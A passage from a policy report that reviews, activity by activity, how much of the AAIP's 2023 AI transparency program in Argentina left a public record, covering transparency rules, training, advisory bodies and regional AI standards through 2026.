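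Marval repeats the agency's figures for its routine work in 2023, including 9,600 complaints and requests for assistance under the data protection law and 887 court orders. It gives none for the AI program, which was only four months old at the end of that year. Reports for 2024 and 2025 would be much more informative, but neither has been found, though the agency may have published them somewhere obscure. If it did not, it failed to follow its own advice. The AAIP's *Instructivo para el cumplimiento de las obligaciones de Transparencia Activa y Proactiva*, its March 2024 instructions on what public bodies should publish, encourages them to post a management report every year.

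### The Observatory on AI

There is no sign of any publication in the Observatory's name. The agency did follow AI rules abroad, since the 2024 guide has an annex, written in June, on how international standards developed. But the annex is a single overview, whereas the program had planned continuous monitoring.

Marval's *RIPD Advances Regional Data Privacy Agenda* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anchorena, the AAIP's head, presented findings from an "Ibero-American Observatory on Personal Data Protection" at the annual meeting of the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, which brings together the region's data protection authorities. Despite the similar name, this observatory is a regional initiative on privacy law in general, and its findings covered trends such as wider duties to report data breaches and stronger protection for minors online. The presentation suggests that Anchorena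 was still following regulation closely, but an Argentine company or ministry would still have had no regular updates on AI rules from the program.

No inventory of automated decision systems has surfaced either, and legislators seem to have lacked one. By May 2026 the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house of Congress, had on file a request for the executive to disclose whether it develops, uses, finances or plans AI systems, predictive models or "digital twins" for public policy, along with each project's official name, the offices responsible, and any legal act or contract behind it. An inventory would have contained much of this information. The AAIP might have kept an internal list, but a housing applicant could not have used it to find out whether software had scored her.

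### Do the transparency rules cover algorithms?

The AAIP missed a good opportunity to make algorithmic transparency routine in March 2024, when it rewrote its active transparency rules through Resolutions 76 and 77.

The *Instructivo*, annexed to Resolution 77, sets the menu of the transparency page for the national administration, state companies and several other kinds of body, and is mandatory for all of them. The menu has no heading for listing a body's algorithms, AI or automated decision systems. Poor communication within the agency probably doesn't explain the omission, because Luciana Carpinacci, who signed the document, headed one of the two directorates in charge of the AI program.

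Some information could still come out indirectly. Article 32 of Law 27.275, which the AAIP reproduces in the *Instructivo*, requires public bodies to publish:

- the requirements and allocation criteria for the benefits they provide;
- their purchases, with the purpose, characteristics, amount and supplier;
- audits and evaluations of their programs.

The housing office would therefore have to publish its criteria for a rent subsidy, and its purchase of the scoring software should appear among its contracts. But an applicant would have to guess that the two were connected, and if the office's staff had written the software, there might be no purchase to find. Under the *Instructivo*, the office need only publish a name, a short description and a link to instructions for each service, which seems to be less than the law requires.

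The AAIP encourages bodies to publish extra information voluntarily, which it calls "proactive transparency", and lets them add their own content at the end of the menu. The housing office could post the guide's 19-item transparency sheet there. The AAIP could not easily have required the sheet in March 2024, three months before the date on the guide. It could have amended the rules afterwards, but there is no sign that it did.

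The rules for the National Transparency Portal don't mention algorithms either. The annex to Resolution 76, the AAIP's *Organización del Sistema de Transparencia y Acceso a la Información*, lists the portal's main functions as handling information requests, helping people direct them, producing statistics and listing frequently requested information. The list is open-ended, so the agency could have put its transparency criteria on the portal, but there is no record that it did.

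Resolution 76 also requires each body's transparency officials to send the AAIP an annual improvement plan and an annual report of results. The agency could have started an inventory with little extra work by adding a question about automated decision systems to these reports. The people whose job is to deal with the AAIP would have answered it, and the agency could easily have noticed a missing answer.

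The AAIP monitors compliance through its Transparency Index, which surveyed 206 bodies for the second half of 2024 (AAIP, 2025). Because the index follows the *Instructivo*, a ministry could probably score well without disclosing any algorithms. The AAIP has therefore only partly fulfilled its promise of transparency criteria, since the guide contains usable criteria but public bodies have no duty to apply them.

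### The advisory council and outside participation

The September 2023 launch notes by IAPP and Beccar Varela and colleagues are the last to mention the Multidisciplinary Advisory Council. There is no record of an act appointing members, a meeting or any advice, so the AAIP probably never formed the council.

If the council is functioning, it should be listed on the AAIP's transparency page. The agency's own *Instructivo* requires public bodies to list their current opportunities for public participation, expressly including advisory councils, or state that they have none. Anyone still unsure could send the agency an information request, which it would have 15 working days to answer, or 30 with an extension.

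The best evidence that the agency worked with outsiders comes from the Federal Council for Transparency (Consejo Federal para la Transparencia), its channel to the provinces. The council's *Informe de gestión 2023* lists three "federal dialogues" on data protection and AI that year, in Salta, Rosario and Córdoba. They included meetings with university rectors, national legislators, judges, provincial officials, ombudsmen and heads of professional associations. There were also three conferences open to the academic community, with panels of local experts and AAIP staff.

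These dialogues were close to the work planned under the governance component. However, the Federal Council gives no dates within the year and does not attribute them to the program, so some or all of them may have taken place before September. They may also have been partly about the data protection bill, which the Federal Council supported in a letter to Congress. The dialogues are enough evidence to call the work with other government bodies partly done, but no more than that.

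The Federal Council also reported a database of 3,026 civil society organizations with influence on public policy, built with the help of Carpinacci's directorate. The database leaves out companies and government offices and was not about AI, so it is not the map of key actors that the program planned, though it could have been a useful starting point for one.

There is no record that the AAIP carried out the participatory strategies on the effects of AI. The closest step was the consultation on the guide in late 2024, but it covered advice to organizations, not what the state should do when AI causes harm.

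### Training, assistance and campaigns

In 2023 the Federal Council offered six courses, with 218 attendees and more than 150 certificates issued. They covered integrity, access to information, data protection, conflicts of interest and public participation. None had AI in its title, although the data protection course may have briefly covered it, so these figures are little evidence of how much of the program was carried out.

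The plan for 2024 was more ambitious. The Consejo Federal para la Transparencia's *Plan Federal de Formación CFT 2024* included a 120-hour university diploma in personal data protection and AI at the Universidad Nacional del Sur. The AAIP was to provide scholarships for each province and the city of Buenos Aires. The plan was meant for the Council's representatives and their teams, the people best placed to take the subject back to provincial governments.

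The AAIP's *Plan federal de formación para la Transparencia*, a course calendar, lists the diploma as running from August to December, with the university's computer science and engineering department as the provider. The calendar describes the teaching as asynchronous, whereas the training plan has live online classes. The agency also scheduled its own course for August on data protection in the digital era and the challenges for the public sector.

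A diploma of that length would have been substantial training, but there are no figures for enrollment, scholarships or graduates. The two documents show only that the course was scheduled, so rating the training "partly done" is slightly generous.

There is less evidence of technical assistance on AI. The Federal Council reported two cases of technical assistance in 2023. La Pampa received a presentation of the data protection bill and asked about good practice for official email, while Santiago del Estero asked about information requests and its legal framework. Neither province seems to have asked about AI. There is also no record of an AI awareness or media literacy campaign for the general public, as the conferences in the three cities were for academics.

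### The record, activity by activity

In the table, "no public record" means that no evidence of the activity has been found. The guide counts as done because organizations can download and use it, though the AAIP still labels it preliminary.

| Activity | Evidence found | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI regulation | Annex on international standards in the guide; work in regional networks; no regular updates | 2024–2026 | Partly done |
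| Documenting automated decision systems | No inventory, and no duty in the transparency rules to report systems | – | No public record |
| Publishing transparency criteria on the portal | A 19-item sheet in the guide; nothing to show that it is on the portal | 2024 | Partly done |
| Mapping key actors | A database of civil society organizations, but not for AI | 2023 | No public record |
| Working with other government bodies | Three federal dialogues, with no stated link to the program | 2023 | Partly done |
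| Creating the Multidisciplinary Advisory Council | No members, meetings or advice | – | No public record |
| Developing strategies with outside participants | Only a consultation on the guide | 2024 | No public record |
| Writing a good-practice guide | A preliminary version | 2024 | Done |
| Training and technical assistance | A 120-hour diploma on the schedule; no attendance figures and no recorded assistance on AI | 2024 | Partly done |
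| Awareness and literacy campaigns | No materials or audience figures | – | No public record |

The agency completed the one activity it could carry out almost alone. The inventory, the council and the strategies all needed others' cooperation, and there is no trace of them. The campaigns don't fit this pattern, since the AAIP could have run at least a small one by itself.

### International work

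The AAIP's international work is better documented than most of the program, though much of it would probably have happened anyway. In 2023 the agency took part in the Global Privacy Assembly, which issued a joint statement on data scraping, the automated collection of data from websites. It also attended the committee for Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. The agency was an observer on the Council of Europe's AI committee and may have contributed to the AI convention, but it does not describe any contribution in the guide.

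The Ibero-American network has since produced two sets of standards. In May 2026 it updated its 2017 general data protection standards, adding guidelines on AI and recommendations for auditing algorithms. The updated standards are a non-binding model for national laws.

The network unanimously approved the second set, the November 2026 standards on AI, which the AEPD called the first international instrument to deal with the subject comprehensively. They cover personal data that an AI system infers about people, a topic the AAIP had emphasized in its guide. Under the standards, data may not be used to train AI just because they are publicly available. People should also be able to find out whether an AI system has used their data, contest the conclusions of an automated decision and demand real human intervention. Other provisions cover generative AI, AI agents, biometrics, emotion recognition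 and data about the nervous system.

Such rules would help a housing applicant a good deal, particularly because the word "real" should rule out an official who approves every score without checking it. But the network cannot create rights in Argentina. Congress would have to do that, and the 2023 bill would have done so if it had passed.

The AAIP's role in the November standards is unclear. It belongs to the network, so it presumably supported the unanimous decision. Marval reports that in May the regional Observatory was preparing a reference framework for the design, deployment and ethical oversight of AI systems. This framework may have been an early version of the November standards or a separate project.

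### The agency in 2025 and 2026

Anchorena was still head of the AAIP in May 2026, and her first term runs until March 2027, so a change of director cannot explain why so much of the plan left no record.

The agency created another program through Resolution 145/2025, published in August 2025, to strengthen personal data protection in the national public administration. Baker McKenzie says its main aim is to bring good data protection practice into the state, and links it to the agency's strategic plan for 2022 to 2026. The new program overlaps with the AI program wherever a public body uses personal data in an AI system. There is no evidence that it replaced the AI program or took staff from it.

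When offices do not publish details of their software, the public can request them, but access to information came under criticism in the same period. *1° Informe de Resultados 2025* (2025), by the Argentine civil society organization Poder Ciudadano, analyzed 63 information requests and concluded that Decree 780/2024 had restricted access. Narrower access makes a ministry more likely to refuse a journalist's request about its scoring software. The finding concerns the government's access rules and does not explain what happened to the AI program.

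Legislators were still trying to fill the legal gap. *Regulación del uso de sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), a bill in the Cámara de Diputados (the lower house), would regulate AI systems where they affect personal data and access to public information, the AAIP's two fields. It starts by amending the data protection law of 2000.

The AAIP's most recent relevant act is Resolution 188/2026, dated 20 November 2026 and published five days later. It deals with model contract clauses for sending personal data abroad. The recitals of *Resolución 188/2026* (2026) explain that Argentine law generally prohibits transfers to countries without adequate data protection, and that standard clauses are one of the most common ways to provide similar protection by contract. The AAIP helped draft the model clauses, which a Council of Europe committee published in October 2024. There are three sets,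 depending on whether each party decides how to use the data or only processes them for someone else.

The recitals mention neither AI nor the program, and they do not cite Resolution 161/2023 among the agency's earlier acts. The clauses could still matter to some AI projects. For example, if the housing office sent applicants' records to an AI provider in a country without adequate data protection, it could use the clauses to set the provider's duties in handling those records. The clauses would not require the office to tell applicants that a model had scored them.
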